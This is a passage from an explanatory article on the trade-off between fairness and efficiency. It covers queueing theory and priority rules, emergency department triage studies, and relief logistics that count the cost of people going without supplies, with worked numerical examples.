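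Small pools also produce large percentage losses, since one person can make up much of the total. In simulated exchanges with 500 pairs, Dickerson and colleagues found average losses below 2%, with far less variation than in small pools. An exchange could therefore reduce the loss from fairness by pooling more pairs, though waiting for them to arrive would delay transplants.

The conflict between equity and efficiency is also larger when inspections are scarce. When Liu and Garg modeled New York with 25% more inspections and the same policies, the conflict became substantially smaller in absolute terms. More inspectors would therefore help both the city as a whole and the worst-served borough, and each would have to give up less for the other.

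### What past records cannot show

Records include only the people and problems that reached the system. New York's data omit trees that nobody reported. If some neighbourhoods report less, treating every report equally will still leave them less protected. The transplant studies include only patients whom doctors had already referred and listed.

People may also change their behaviour when the rules change. Residents might report more trees if inspections became faster, and doctors might choose different treatments if those treatments affected their patients' place in line. Replaying old reports and listings cannot show either response.

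Predictions are least reliable for the patients whom a new rule would treat most differently. If the old rules gave few hearts to relatively healthy patients, estimates of how well such patients would do are based on fewer cases. Proportional fairness would send 28% of hearts to the healthiest group, compared with 4% under the older official rules, so its estimated total relies heavily on those few cases.

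Liu and Garg also had to choose the weights, which they did in consultation with the parks department. The department had no risk ratings for trees that nobody had inspected, and its staff thought the existing ratings differed too little between types of report. The policies kept most of their advantage under other weights, but when the weights were almost equal, all the policies were about equally efficient. Liu and Garg left out 2020, when a tropical storm dominated the reports and the city brought in other agencies. The study therefore cannot show how much efficiency the city would give up for equity in an emergency, when inspectors are scarcest.

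Comparing transplant rates before and after the American kidney list began crediting patients for lost waiting time captures how hospitals and patients actually responded, which a replay cannot do. The comparison does not show whether total life-years rose or fell.

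## What does putting urgent cases first do to everyone else in the queue?

New York's parks department can shorten waits in one borough by sending it inspectors from another. A service with a single queue can shorten some people's waits without moving staff, by changing who goes next, but everyone else then waits longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of both changes.

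### How long each group waits

The arrival rate is the average number of people who join a queue per hour, and the service rate is the average number a server can handle per hour when busy. The load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If it is below 1, the server can keep up on average, but a queue still forms whenever several people arrive close together or someone takes a long time to serve.

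Suppose a clinic has one doctor, and each treatment takes an hour on average. An average of 0.3 urgent patients and 0.5 routine ones arrive each hour, so the load is 0.8. Patients arrive at random, and treatment times follow an exponential distribution, with many short and a few very long. If the doctor sees patients in order of arrival, urgent and routine patients both wait an average of load / (1 − load) = 0.8/0.2 = 4 hours.

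Under strict priority, the doctor takes any waiting urgent patient before any routine one, but never interrupts a treatment. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the waits under this rule. He worked in the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, and his example was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. The average wait for class *k* is

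*R* / [(1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ)],

where *R* is the average time left on the treatment in progress when a patient arrives, counting zero if the doctor is free, and σₖ is the combined load of class *k* and every class above it.

The formula adds up everything a new patient has to wait for. In the clinic, *R* is 0.8 hours, because the doctor is busy 80% of the time and an exponential treatment in progress has an average of one hour left. An urgent patient waits for that treatment to end and then an hour for each urgent patient already in line. If urgent patients wait an average of *W* hours, an average of 0.3*W* of them are in line, so *W* = 0.8 + 0.3*W*, which gives 1.14 hours. A routine patient waits an average of 5.71 hours, which covers the treatment in progress, everyone already in line, and every urgent patient who arrives in the meantime.

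### Priority moves the delay without reducing it

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that the order of service doesn't change the sum of each class's load times its average wait. In the clinic, order of arrival gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.2, and strict priority gives 0.3 × 1.14 + 0.5 × 5.71 = 3.2. Urgent and routine treatments both take an hour on average, so 3.2 is also the average number of people waiting. Either way, the doctor treats 0.8 patients an hour and the average patient waits 4 hours. Strict priority shortens the average urgent wait by 2.86 hours and lengthens the average routine wait by 1.71 hours, and these changes cancel because there are five routine patients for every three urgent ones.

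*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982), a short proof by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, shows that if each patient's wait is multiplied by their treatment time, the total is the same in any order. If two patients seen one after the other, with treatments lasting *p* and *q* hours, swap places, the one who went first waits *q* hours longer and the other waits *p* hours less. Multiplying each change by that patient's treatment time gives a rise of *pq* and a fall of *pq*, which cancel. Repeated swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total stays the same.

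The law assumes that the doctor never sits idle while someone is waiting, never interrupts a treatment, and needs the same time to treat a patient whenever the treatment starts. The last assumption may well fail for urgent patients, since someone who deteriorates in the waiting room can need more care. Treating them first would then reduce the total work as well as shift delay between patients. Dijkstra also showed that the law can fail with more than one server. Suppose two doctors face three patients who arrive together and need 1, 1 and 2 hours of treatment. If both short cases go first, the long case waits an hour, and the total wait weighted by treatment time is 2. If a short and a long case go first, the other short case waits an hour, and the weighted total is 1.

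Putting urgent cases first can reduce harm even when total waiting stays the same. Suppose an hour's wait does ten times as much harm to an urgent patient as to a routine one. For each hour the clinic runs, serving patients in order of arrival then causes 0.3 × 4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 14 units of harm, more than twice the 6.3 units under strict priority. The average wait is 4 hours under both rules, so a manager who tracked only that average would miss the difference.

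### What happens near full load

If routine arrivals rise from 0.5 to 0.65 an hour, the load reaches 0.95. When patients are seen in order of arrival, all patients wait 19 hours on average. Under strict priority, urgent patients wait 1.36 hours, hardly more than before, while routine patients wait 27 hours.

Routine patients get only the time that urgent ones leave over. Urgent cases take 30% of the doctor's hours and routine cases need another 65%, which leaves 5% spare. A backlog therefore clears very slowly, and by the conservation law nearly all of it falls on routine patients. If routine arrivals rose, the routine wait would grow without limit as the load approached 100%, while the urgent wait would approach 1.43 hours.

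Most of the 27 hours comes from the load, though. Routine patients would wait 19 hours even without priority, so priority adds about 8. Abolishing it would raise the urgent wait from 1.36 hours to 19. If the doctor could treat 1.1 patients an hour instead of 1, the routine wait under strict priority would fall from 27 hours to about 8.

Waits also depend on how many patients are classed as urgent. If staff in the original clinic, with a load of 0.8, reclassify 0.2 of the 0.5 routine arrivals as urgent, the urgent wait rises from 1.14 hours to 1.6, and the wait for the remaining routine patients rises from 5.71 to 8. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulates an outpatient session with 368 patients and an AI system that revises their urgency ratings as it collects more information. The revisions increased the number of patients in the top two of four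 classes from 49 to about 203 and shrank the lowest class from 161 to about 50. Critical patients waited far less than the 36 minutes they would have waited in order of arrival, but the patients left in the lowest class waited longer. The simulation treats the upgrades as correct. In a real clinic, someone would have to check whether more than half the patients should go ahead of the rest.

### The c-mu rule

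Strict priority for urgent cases minimizes harm in the clinic because both kinds of treatment take equally long. When treatment times differ, the best order also depends on them. Let *c* be the harm a patient suffers per hour of waiting and μ (mu) the service rate for that kind of patient, so that treatment takes 1/μ hours on average.

Dijkstra's swap works here too. Suppose two patients are next in line. If patient 1 goes first, patient 2 waits an extra 1/μ₁ hours, which adds *c*₂/μ₁ of harm. If patient 2 goes first, the added harm is *c*₁/μ₂. Nobody behind them is affected, because the two treatments take the same total time in either order. Patient 1 should therefore go first if *c*₂/μ₁ < *c*₁/μ₂, or equivalently if *c*₂μ₂ < *c*₁μ₁. Any line that is not in descending order of *c*μ contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the harm, so the best order runs from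 the highest *c*μ to the lowest.

The product measures the harm averted per hour of the doctor's time, the same quantity used to send the repair crews to town B. Ranking patients by it can put a less urgent patient first. Suppose the urgent patient suffers 10 units of harm an hour and needs an hour's treatment, while the routine patient suffers 1 unit an hour and needs a five-minute prescription renewal. The products are 10 × 1 = 10 and 1 × 12 = 12, so the renewal goes first. The urgent patient then waits five minutes longer, which adds 0.83 units of harm, but the routine patient waits an hour less, which avoids 1 unit.

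The rule also pushes back people who take longer to treat for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. If two patients suffer equally from waiting but one needs an interpreter and takes 90 minutes instead of 60, that patient always goes second. A hospital that thinks this is unfair would have to give the slower patient at least 1.5 times the other's priority weight and accept more total harm from waiting.

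### When waiting gets worse with time

The basic rule assumes that each hour of waiting does as much harm as the last, but for many patients the tenth hour is worse than the first. In 1995, Van Mieghem proposed a generalized version that uses each patient's current rate of harm, so the doctor takes the patient for whom that rate multiplied by μ is highest. *Optimality of the generalized cμ rule in the moderate deviation regime* (2015) describes this version as a localized form of the older rule, in which *c* changes with the state of the queue.

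Suppose an urgent patient's harm per hour is 10 times the hours already waited, and a routine patient's is equal to the hours waited. An urgent patient who has waited half an hour is then suffering at a rate of 5, and a routine patient who has waited six hours at a rate of 6. If their treatments take equally long, the routine patient goes first. Under the basic rule, the urgent patient would go first however long the routine patient had waited.

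Van Mieghem's result is asymptotic, meaning that the rule's cost gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost as the load approaches 1. His proof also had gaps. The rule ranks people by how long they have waited so far, but the conditions for lowest cost concern the total time each person spends in the system, and he did not prove that following the rule satisfies them. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) identifies the missing steps and gives conditions under which the original claims hold.

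The rule also requires that harm never slow down as the wait goes on. The frozen finger violates this because the harm mounts quickly for some hours, then stops once the tissue is dead. The patient still needs care after that, but there is little reason to treat them ahead of others. A rule that looks only at the current rate of harm can also pass over a patient who is stable now but will be in danger in an hour.

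### When the people waiting respond to the rule

*An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) points out that a planner cannot apply the c-mu rule without knowing each person's *c*. A triage nurse can estimate it from symptoms. If patients state their own urgency and lose nothing by exaggerating, everyone has a reason to claim the top class, and the queue goes back to order of arrival.

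Charging for priority makes it expensive to exaggerate urgency, but it helps only if the prices suit the purpose. An owner who wants the most revenue can sell priority cheaply to people who don't mind waiting, which makes the ordinary line worse, and then charge more to those who do mind. Priority then no longer goes to the people whom waiting harms most. Haviv and Ravner (2015), in *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, design prices that lead customers to buy priority in an order similar to the c-mu rule's. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so such prices suit a freight depot better than an emergency room.

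People can also leave the queue. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) analyses customers who weigh the value of being served against the cost of waiting. When customers are served in order of arrival, anyone who found it worthwhile to join has no reason to leave later, because the line ahead only gets shorter. Under strict priority, higher-priority arrivals can make the line ahead of low-priority customers longer, so those customers decide whether to stay based on how many people of each class are present.

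Under strict priority, each person ahead of a routine patient in the clinic adds 1/0.7 = 1.43 hours to the expected wait, because urgent patients keep arriving. If nobody else leaves, a routine patient willing to wait 7 hours would join behind as many as seven people in order of arrival, but behind only four under strict priority. One more urgent arrival could then lead that patient to go home. When patients leave, the conservation law no longer applies, because the order affects who gets served. Average waits may even fall because some patients leave untreated.

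### Claims that grow with waiting

Accumulating priority is a compromise between strict priority and order of arrival. Patients earn points for each hour they wait, urgent patients earn them faster, and the doctor next sees whoever has the most. If urgent patients earn four points an hour and routine patients one, an urgent patient who has waited an hour ties with a routine patient who has waited four. If all treatments take the same time, this is the generalized c-mu rule for patients whose harm per hour grows in proportion to their wait. But most research on accumulating priority does not try to minimize a cost. *LookAhead* (2026), on scheduling when the cost of delay changes over time, notes that these models analyse waiting times instead.

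Kleinrock's formulas for accumulating priority give the following average waits in the clinic, in hours.

| Order of service | Urgent, load 0.8 | Routine, load 0.8 | Urgent, load 0.95 | Routine, load 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 4 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| Accumulating, 4 points to 1 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| Strict priority | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 27.1 |

At the lower load, urgent patients wait about an hour longer under accumulating priority than under strict priority, and routine patients wait about half an hour less. At the higher load, urgent patients wait nearly six hours longer. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) prove in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* that as the load approaches 1, the average wait of every class grows without limit under accumulating priority, but under strict priority only the lowest class's average wait does.

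If routine arrivals rise to 0.8 an hour, the load is 1.1 and the backlog grows by one patient every ten hours, whatever order patients are seen in. Cobham first said his formula covered this case too, but he withdrew the claim in *Letter to the Editor* (1955). Under strict priority, urgent patients still wait only about 1.4 hours on average. Under accumulating priority, with urgent patients gaining priority four times as fast as routine ones, after 1,000 hours at this load urgent patients would be waiting about 29 hours and routine patients about 114.

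Oz and colleagues therefore suggest using accumulating priority in normal times and strict priority when the load nears capacity. In one simulation, a sudden rise in low-priority arrivals took the load from 0.7 to 0.999. All the queues grew under accumulating priority, but after the switch to strict priority, only the lowest class still had a long queue. Alternatively, a hospital could use accumulating priority among the upper classes and always serve the lowest class last. Either way, the lowest class bears the whole shortage, so the hospital needs to be confident about which patients it puts there.

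Researchers developed recent models of accumulating priority with health care in mind, where managers often have waiting targets, such as treating 90% of a class within 30 minutes. Managers can tune the rate at which each class earns points to meet as many targets as possible, which strict priority doesn't allow. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, study a version in which routine patients earn nothing for an initial period, which protects urgent patients a little more. They found that for some targets the best initial period is always zero, so the simpler system without one does better.

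*Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department* (Furian, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reviews simulations of accumulating priority, in which patients gain points as they wait. In one simulation, this method balanced the length of stay across triage levels better than a fast-track unit or separate streams of patients. Another simulation scored emergency departments on total waiting and on the share of patients who saw a doctor within the target time. It found no significant difference between the standard method and a version in which a patient's points stop growing at the target time.

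Furian and colleagues then tried to improve on the points system. They simulated many days in a typical department, used hindsight to compute a near-optimal schedule for each, and trained a machine-learning model to imitate those schedules using what staff would have known at the time, such as queue lengths and the time of day. The model did significantly better than accumulating priority in most of the settings they tested. But a patient who can check a points total could hardly check why the model chose someone else.

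### How emergency departments order patients

Hospitals classify emergency patients by urgency but often don't specify who should be seen next. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale has five levels, each with a target waiting time. For example, 95% of level-2 patients should see a doctor within 15 minutes, and 90% of level-3 patients within 30. The scale has no rule for choosing among the people waiting.

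*Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2019) analyzes more than 186,000 admissions at the four largest emergency departments in the Vancouver area. Staff departed from order of arrival 39.7% of the time among patients at triage level 2 and 52.8% of the time among those at level 3. When patients of both levels were waiting, staff took a less urgent level-3 patient 57.1% of the time. Strict priority would never allow this, but level-3 patients outnumbered level-2 patients by about three to one, and they still waited roughly twice as long on average. Depending on the level and the hospital, between 23% and 47% of these patients were seen within the target time.

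Ding and colleagues fitted a model to about 170,000 choices to find out how staff chose among waiting patients. The model scores each patient by triage level, time waited and medical condition, and assumes that staff are more likely to choose a patient with a higher score. In all four departments, a long wait could lift a level-3 patient above a level-2 patient who had just arrived, as it can under accumulating priority.

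However, the score nearly stopped rising after 8.5 to 18.4 minutes for level 2 and about 19 minutes for level 3, near the official targets of 15 and 30. At one hospital, each minute of waiting before that point raised a level-2 patient's odds of being next by 34.5%, and each minute after it by 0.1%. More than three-quarters of the observations came after that point. Once patients had waited past the target, staff chose among them mostly by medical condition, and someone who had waited two hours had little advantage over someone who had waited one.

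A target that counts only whether patients were seen in time would produce this pattern, because seeing a patient who is already late does not improve the result. None of the four departments paid staff for meeting the targets or penalized them for missing them, but hospitals had to report their performance. Ding and colleagues consider the targets a likely cause but do not claim to have proved it. The pattern may also be partly good medicine, because when every patient is late, a nurse has reason to consider who is sickest. It becomes hard to defend when two similar patients have waited very different times.

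The staff also appeared to ignore how long treatment would take. Models that included expected treatment time fitted worse than the one that left it out, so in terms of the c-mu rule, staff used *c* but not μ. Ding and colleagues think departments could reduce total harm by considering both, which would probably require doctors to help choose the next patient. Their analysis excluded the last choice of each doctor's shift, when staff were more likely to pick a less complicated case.

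Patients who are seen early can still have long stays. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) examined 1,754 emergency visits and found that the most critical patients stayed an average of 5.8 hours, while level-2 patients, the next most urgent, stayed an average of 8.0 hours, with one stay of 46.6 hours. The suggested explanation is that staff start tests on level-2 patients and then repeatedly leave them when a critical patient arrives. Cobham's formula does not cover this because it assumes each patient needs the doctor only once. The figures can't confirm the explanation, since they measure the whole stay and some level-2 patients may need more tests. The wait for triage is also unknown because the log recorded it as one second for every visit.

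A queue can also treat people at the same triage level differently. In *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026) analysed 413,893 visits to a Boston emergency department, comparing patients within each level by age, gender, race, language and insurance. With so many visits, almost every difference was statistically significant, so they relied on effect sizes. Race, gender, language and insurance each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in length of stay at every level. Age accounted for slightly more, but only at the two least urgent levels.

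Insurance and language were more strongly associated with how far a visit departed from the usual sequence of steps, and with whether the patient was admitted or sent home. These associations are hard to interpret because the records didn't include patients' other illnesses, and because most Americans over 65 share one public insurer, so insurance partly reflects age. The study also treated patients with unknown insurance or language as separate groups. If hospitals record those details more fully for people they admit, the unknown groups would have lower admission rates for that reason alone.

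Length of stay can also miss unfairness in the order in which patients are seen. Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* reports a study at Yale New Haven Hospital, which found that patients who were Black, Hispanic or Latino, who spoke Spanish or who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were more likely to be skipped in line and to receive treatment in a hallway. Being skipped for twenty minutes during an eight-hour visit would hardly affect the Boston figures.

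### How much data it takes to show that a policy is fair

A hospital comparing triage rules has to decide which measure of waiting to equalize between groups, then find out whether each rule equalizes it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, distinguish the efficiency a fair policy gives up from the amount of data needed to identify it. They compare three measures of a group's waiting: the average, the 90th percentile (the wait that one patient in ten exceeds), and the average of the worst 10%. If the waits of two groups differ only by a constant shift, all three measures give the same gap. The same policies then count as fair and the same efficiency is lost whichever measure the hospital uses, but the amount of data needed depends on the measure.

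Verifying equality between groups takes more data for the worst 10% of waits than for the average, because the worst 10% includes few patients and their waits vary most. In a test with occasional very long waits, it took more than three times as much. The data needed also grow with the inverse square of a policy's distance from the permitted limit. If the hospital allows a gap of 10 minutes between groups, confirming that a policy with a true gap of 9 minutes qualifies takes about four times as much data as confirming one with a gap of 8.

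Liu and colleagues also simulated an emergency department that had to choose among 12 policies, including order of arrival, priority by urgency and several fast-track rules. Some patients needed help with communication. The team set the permitted gap for each measure so that the same policy was best on all three. With 5,000 simulated days of data, the hospital could be 85% sure of picking that policy by comparing average waits, but not by using either of the other measures. The simulation counted a day separately for each of the two patient groups, so a real hospital would need at least 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to collect as much data.

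Strict priority harms the lowest-priority class through its longest waits, which take the most data to compare. A hospital that checks only averages can reach a conclusion sooner, but it may miss a group whose typical wait is normal and whose worst waits are much longer than anyone else's.

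## What do relief operations lose when they minimize logistics cost?

When a relief agency has only one truck, serving one place makes every other place wait longer. Some trips also cost far more than others. Planning methods borrowed from commercial trucking keep costs low, but after a disaster the cheapest plan may leave out the villages that are hardest to reach.

### Why the commercial objective fails

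A company that supplies shops can safely minimize its costs because its customers pay. A missed delivery loses a sale, so planners normally require the optimization program to fill every order. People who have just lost their homes usually pay nothing for relief, so the agency's accounts look the same whether they go without water for an hour or for three days. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, call this suffering an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Large disasters also destroy the markets where people would otherwise buy supplies, so no price reflects how badly they need those supplies.

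When supplies are too scarce to meet every need, an optimization model that requires meeting them all has no solution. Without that requirement, the cheapest plan is to send nothing. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras find a fault in each of several repairs planners have tried. Requiring a minimum number of deliveries per village may also be impossible, so planners loosen the rule until a solution exists, and the plan then depends on how far they loosened it. A small fixed penalty for missing a village can be cheaper than a long trip, so the village gets nothing. Minimizing total unmet demand treats two villages that lack the same amount of food as equally urgent, even if one has waited a day and the other four. It also assumes that unmet demand accumulates, but a person who has not eaten for three days cannot eat three days' food when the truck arrives.

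Measuring tonnes delivered per dollar would be even worse, because every tonne of low-priority goods would improve the score. According to the same paper, about 60% of the material that arrives in an area after a large disaster is low-priority goods that nobody should have sent.

### Counting suffering as a cost

Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, proposed that relief planners minimize social cost, the sum of logistics cost and deprivation cost. If γ(*t*) is the deprivation cost to one person of going without a good for *t* hours, then

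social cost = logistics cost + Σ (people × γ(*t*)).

The sum has one term for each delivery, where *t* is the time since people there last had supplies. It also has one term for each place at the end of the plan, where *t* is how long people there have been waiting by then. Without these final terms, a village that never got a delivery would add nothing to the sum.

The function γ rises faster and faster with time, because a few hours without water are unpleasant but a few days are fatal. If γ(*t*) were *t*² with *t* in days, one person who waited four days would add 16 to the total, while four people who waited a day each would together add 4. An optimizer with this objective therefore tends to spread a shortage over many short waits. Moreno, Alem and colleagues (2018), in *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns*, report that exponential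 curves, which grow by a fixed percentage each hour, fit the survey evidence best.

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras made two simplifications to turn this into a working model. They treat everyone as identical, because an agency arriving after a disaster rarely knows much about individuals. They also assume that a delivery fully relieves any earlier suffering, so the time people have gone without supplies is counted from zero again. Holguín-Veras and colleagues had recognized a harder case, in which going without supplies does permanent damage, as when a child is badly malnourished for a month.

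### Two villages and one truck

Suppose villages A and B have 100 people each. A delivery to A costs $50 in truck time, and one to B costs $250. The agency has five loads and one truck, which makes one delivery a day for five days. On day 6 a convoy will supply both villages. A person who waits *t* days for supplies suffers a deprivation cost of $*t*², and each delivery to a village resets *t* to zero for the people there.

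| Schedule | Truck cost | Deprivation cost in A | Deprivation cost in B | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five loads to A | $250 | $600 | $3,600 | $4,450 |
| A on days 1, 3 and 5, B on days 2 and 4 | $650 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $2,850 |
| B on days 1, 3 and 5, A on days 2 and 4 | $850 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $3,050 |

The cheapest schedule sends all five loads to A, and people in B wait six days. The schedule in the second row costs $400 more in truck time but reduces deprivation costs by $2,000, and no other schedule has a lower social cost.

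The result depends on γ rising faster the longer a person waits. The waits in each village add up to six days under any schedule. If each day without supplies cost $1 however long a person had already waited, deprivation would cost $1,200 in total whichever schedule was used, and sending every load to A would be best.

Minimizing social cost does not guarantee that B gets anything, either. If a trip to B cost more than $450, the truck would go there only once under the best plan, and above $1,650 it would never go. At the original $250, it would also never go if only 10 people lived in B. *Dynamics of Deprivation Cost in Last Mile Distribution*, a dissertation, proposes minimizing the largest deprivation cost instead of the sum. In the example, nobody would then wait more than two days, whatever the trip to B cost. This applies max-min fairness to waiting, with the usual drawback that one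 very remote village can use up most of the truck's time.

### What the computed comparisons found

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras tested their method on an imagined disaster in New Orleans. An agency must supply 11,731 people with three litres of drinking water each per day for ten days. Its trucks cost $50 an hour and travel at two miles an hour, a speed that matches real post-disaster operations. With ten distribution points, the plans that minimize social cost had the following results.

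| Share of the needed water available | Hours a day without water, per person | Travel cost | Deprivation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | $39,000 | $37,000 |
| 75% | 6 | $61,000 | $445,000 |
| 50% | 12 | $129,000 | $946,000 |
| 25% | 18 | $68,000 | $2,310,000 |

When the agency has a quarter of the water it needs, travel makes up 3% of the social cost. Between the last two rows, the water supply fell, and people went without water for 18 hours a day instead of 12. The cost of the trucks almost halved because there was less water to carry, so a manager who watched only the travel budget would think the operation had improved.

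When there is enough water, travel accounts for half of the total. If an agency can meet every need on time, deprivation cost disappears and minimizing social cost is the same as minimizing logistics cost. A tool like the World Food Programme's Optimus can therefore safely minimize logistics cost once staff have decided who should get what and have the food to supply them.

Another test in the same paper had five distribution points with equal needs and half the supplies required over 240 hours. The optimal plan sent the nearest place 40 tiny loads, each enough for about an hour, and sent the other four between 13 and 15 full truckloads each. People in the nearest place never waited more than about five hours at a time, but they went without for 200 of the 240 hours, compared with 110 in the farthest place. Their deprivation cost, by the model's own measure, was also higher, at about $14,200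 against $9,500. The plan favored tiny loads for the nearest place because short trips are cheap and the model resets deprivation time to zero after every delivery, however small. Few people would agree that an hour's supply makes up for five hours of thirst, so this assumption matters most when loads are small.

Moreno and colleagues are more optimistic about fairness. They used data from the 2011 floods and landslides in the mountains of Rio de Janeiro state, which killed more than 1,000 people and displaced around 30,000. Their model decides where to open relief centres and how many vehicles to use before anyone knows which roads will be passable. Distribution between the affected areas became more even both when they added deprivation cost to logistics cost and when they minimized deprivation cost first and considered logistics cost only afterwards. This fits the five-place test, since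 counting deprivation can narrow the gaps that the cheapest plan leaves, without closing them.

Huang and colleagues treat equity as a goal separate from cost and speed, and they do not convert suffering into money. They tested three measures of inequity on the same set of routing problems: the largest gap between places in the share of need met, the standard deviation of those shares, and a penalty built from straight-line segments. The choice of measure affects which deliveries improve the objective. If three villages get 100%, 50% and 50% of what they need, raising one of the last two to 75% lowers the standard deviation from about 24 to 20 points but leaves the largest gap at 50, so helping that village would not improve an objective based only on the gap.

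Some changes reduce both delivery cost and deprivation cost. When Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras let trucks carry urgent and less urgent goods together, total social cost fell by 11.6%. Delivery cost fell by 20% and deprivation cost by less than 4%, so most of the gain went to the agency. *Emergency Relief Routing Models for Injured Victims Considering Equity and Priority*, which uses the 2017 Houston flood as its case, finds a similar advantage in combining transport for people with different degrees of injury, especially when supplies are limited.

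These models are hard to use in the situations they are meant for. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras could not solve their full model and had to simplify it. The simpler version still found no solution for more than 50 distribution points when supplies covered half the need or less, though they say agencies rarely deliver to more than 30 or 40. For *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief*, Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011) interviewed relief organizations and concluded that field staff often lack the training and support to run the complex software that industry uses. Staff may also not know which roads are open. An alternating schedule like the one for the two villages needs no software, and a driver could follow it from memory.

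### Putting a price on going without

Researchers usually estimate deprivation cost from surveys that ask people to make hypothetical choices, such as between free water in 12 hours and water now for $10. If about half of the respondents would pay, avoiding the 12-hour wait is worth roughly $10 to a typical person. If about half would pay $30 to avoid a 24-hour wait, avoiding the second 12 hours is worth twice as much as avoiding the first, and the curve of deprivation cost over time bends upwards. A statistical model can estimate the whole curve from answers to many such questions.

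The respondents are usually not thirsty when they answer, and how much they would pay depends on their wealth. Using one curve for everyone in a disaster area keeps a poor family's thirst from counting less than a rich family's. The problem returns when an agency works in several countries. Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions*, point out that published curves for the same good can differ by a factor of three or more. If γ in the two-village example were a third as high, the best plan would visit B once instead of twice. A country whose survey respondents could afford to pay less could then get fewer deliveries for the same thirst.

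An agency that declines to send a $500 truck to 100 people has decided that the delivery is worth less than $5 per person, compared with whatever else the money could buy. Some people object to putting any price on suffering, but stating the price lets others see and dispute that decision. The stated price may still be wrong, and a figure from a survey can seem more authoritative than it is. Diehlmann and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to rate suffering from 0 to 10. This avoids money, but planners who want to compare suffering with truck costs then have to choose a conversion rate themselves.

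Diehlmann and colleagues mainly object that adding logistics cost to the estimated cost of suffering assumes every organization gives the two equal weight. A charity with a fixed budget may have to treat a euro spent on fuel differently from a euro of estimated suffering. They also doubt that "money should not matter if lives are in danger", since money saved on one operation can pay for other help.

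In one example, a plane carries bottled water for 800 people and can land in one of two cities. City A has 600 people and city B has 200, and trucks must take the rest of the water to the other city. If the plane lands in A, the trucks use a poor road, cost €560 and reach B four hours later. If it lands in B, one heavy truck reaches A in two hours for €280. Under one published curve, the deprivation cost is €1,114 for landing in A and €1,377 for landing in B. Adding the trucking cost gives social costs of €1,674 and €1,657, so the plane should land in B. If the curve is three times as high, the social costs are €3,902 and €4,411, and the plane should land in A.

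They propose rescaling each cost so that the best value among the efficient plans counts as 0 and the worst as 1. The manager then minimizes

α × rescaled logistics cost + (1 − α) × rescaled deprivation cost,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on logistics. Landing in A scores α and landing in B scores 1 − α, so the plane lands in A if the manager gives more weight to deprivation. Tripling the curve changes nothing, which removes the need for an accurate survey. In a larger case, a hypothetical contamination of Berlin's tap water, the planners must choose which of 12 warehouses to open to supply 631 schools. Opening more of them costs more and shortens the wait, and Diehlmann and colleagues argue that varying α makes this trade-off clearer to the people deciding.

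The rescaling discards the size of the harm, so landing in A would get the same score whether it averted €263 of suffering or €263,000. It can also let an option nobody wants decide between the others. Suppose α is 0.45, so the plane lands in A, and then a third airport opens with logistics costs of €100 and a deprivation cost of €2,000. Its high deprivation cost stretches the scale and shrinks the rescaled difference in deprivation between A and B. B now has the lowest score, 0.34, compared with 0.45 for A and 0.55 for the new airport, so the plane lands in B. A plain sum with a stated exchange rate between fuel and suffering would avoid this fault, but someone would have to defend the rate.

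### The United Nations' "hyper-prioritized" appeals

Aid agencies decide who comes first long before they plan truck routes. Each year the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) publishes the Global Humanitarian Overview, which combines appeals for most of the world's large crises. At the start of 2025, these appeals aimed to help 189.5 million people. In June, after donor governments made deep cuts, OCHA published a "hyper-prioritized" version that aimed to help 114.4 million, or 38.3% of the people in need according to the charity Concern Worldwide. OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, wrote that the original appeal still stood.

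The UN's needs assessments grade conditions in each area as minimal (1), stress (2), severe (3), extreme (4) or catastrophic (5). Planners started the June list with the areas graded 4 or 5. The grades do not take logistics cost into account.

OCHA's 2026 *Global Humanitarian Overview* kept this approach. It aimed to help 135 million of the 239 million people in need for $33 billion, and named 87 million of them as the immediate priority, for $23 billion. That is about $264 for each person in the priority group and at most $208 for each of the other 48 million. If exactly $23 billion had arrived, an agency trying to reach the most people could have helped all 48 million first and then about 49 million of the priority group, for a total of 97 million. Putting the worst-off first would therefore reach about 10 million fewer people, or roughly 10%. These figures are based on averages, so the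 true difference could be larger or smaller, but 10% is within the range of losses from fairness in most systems where they have been measured.

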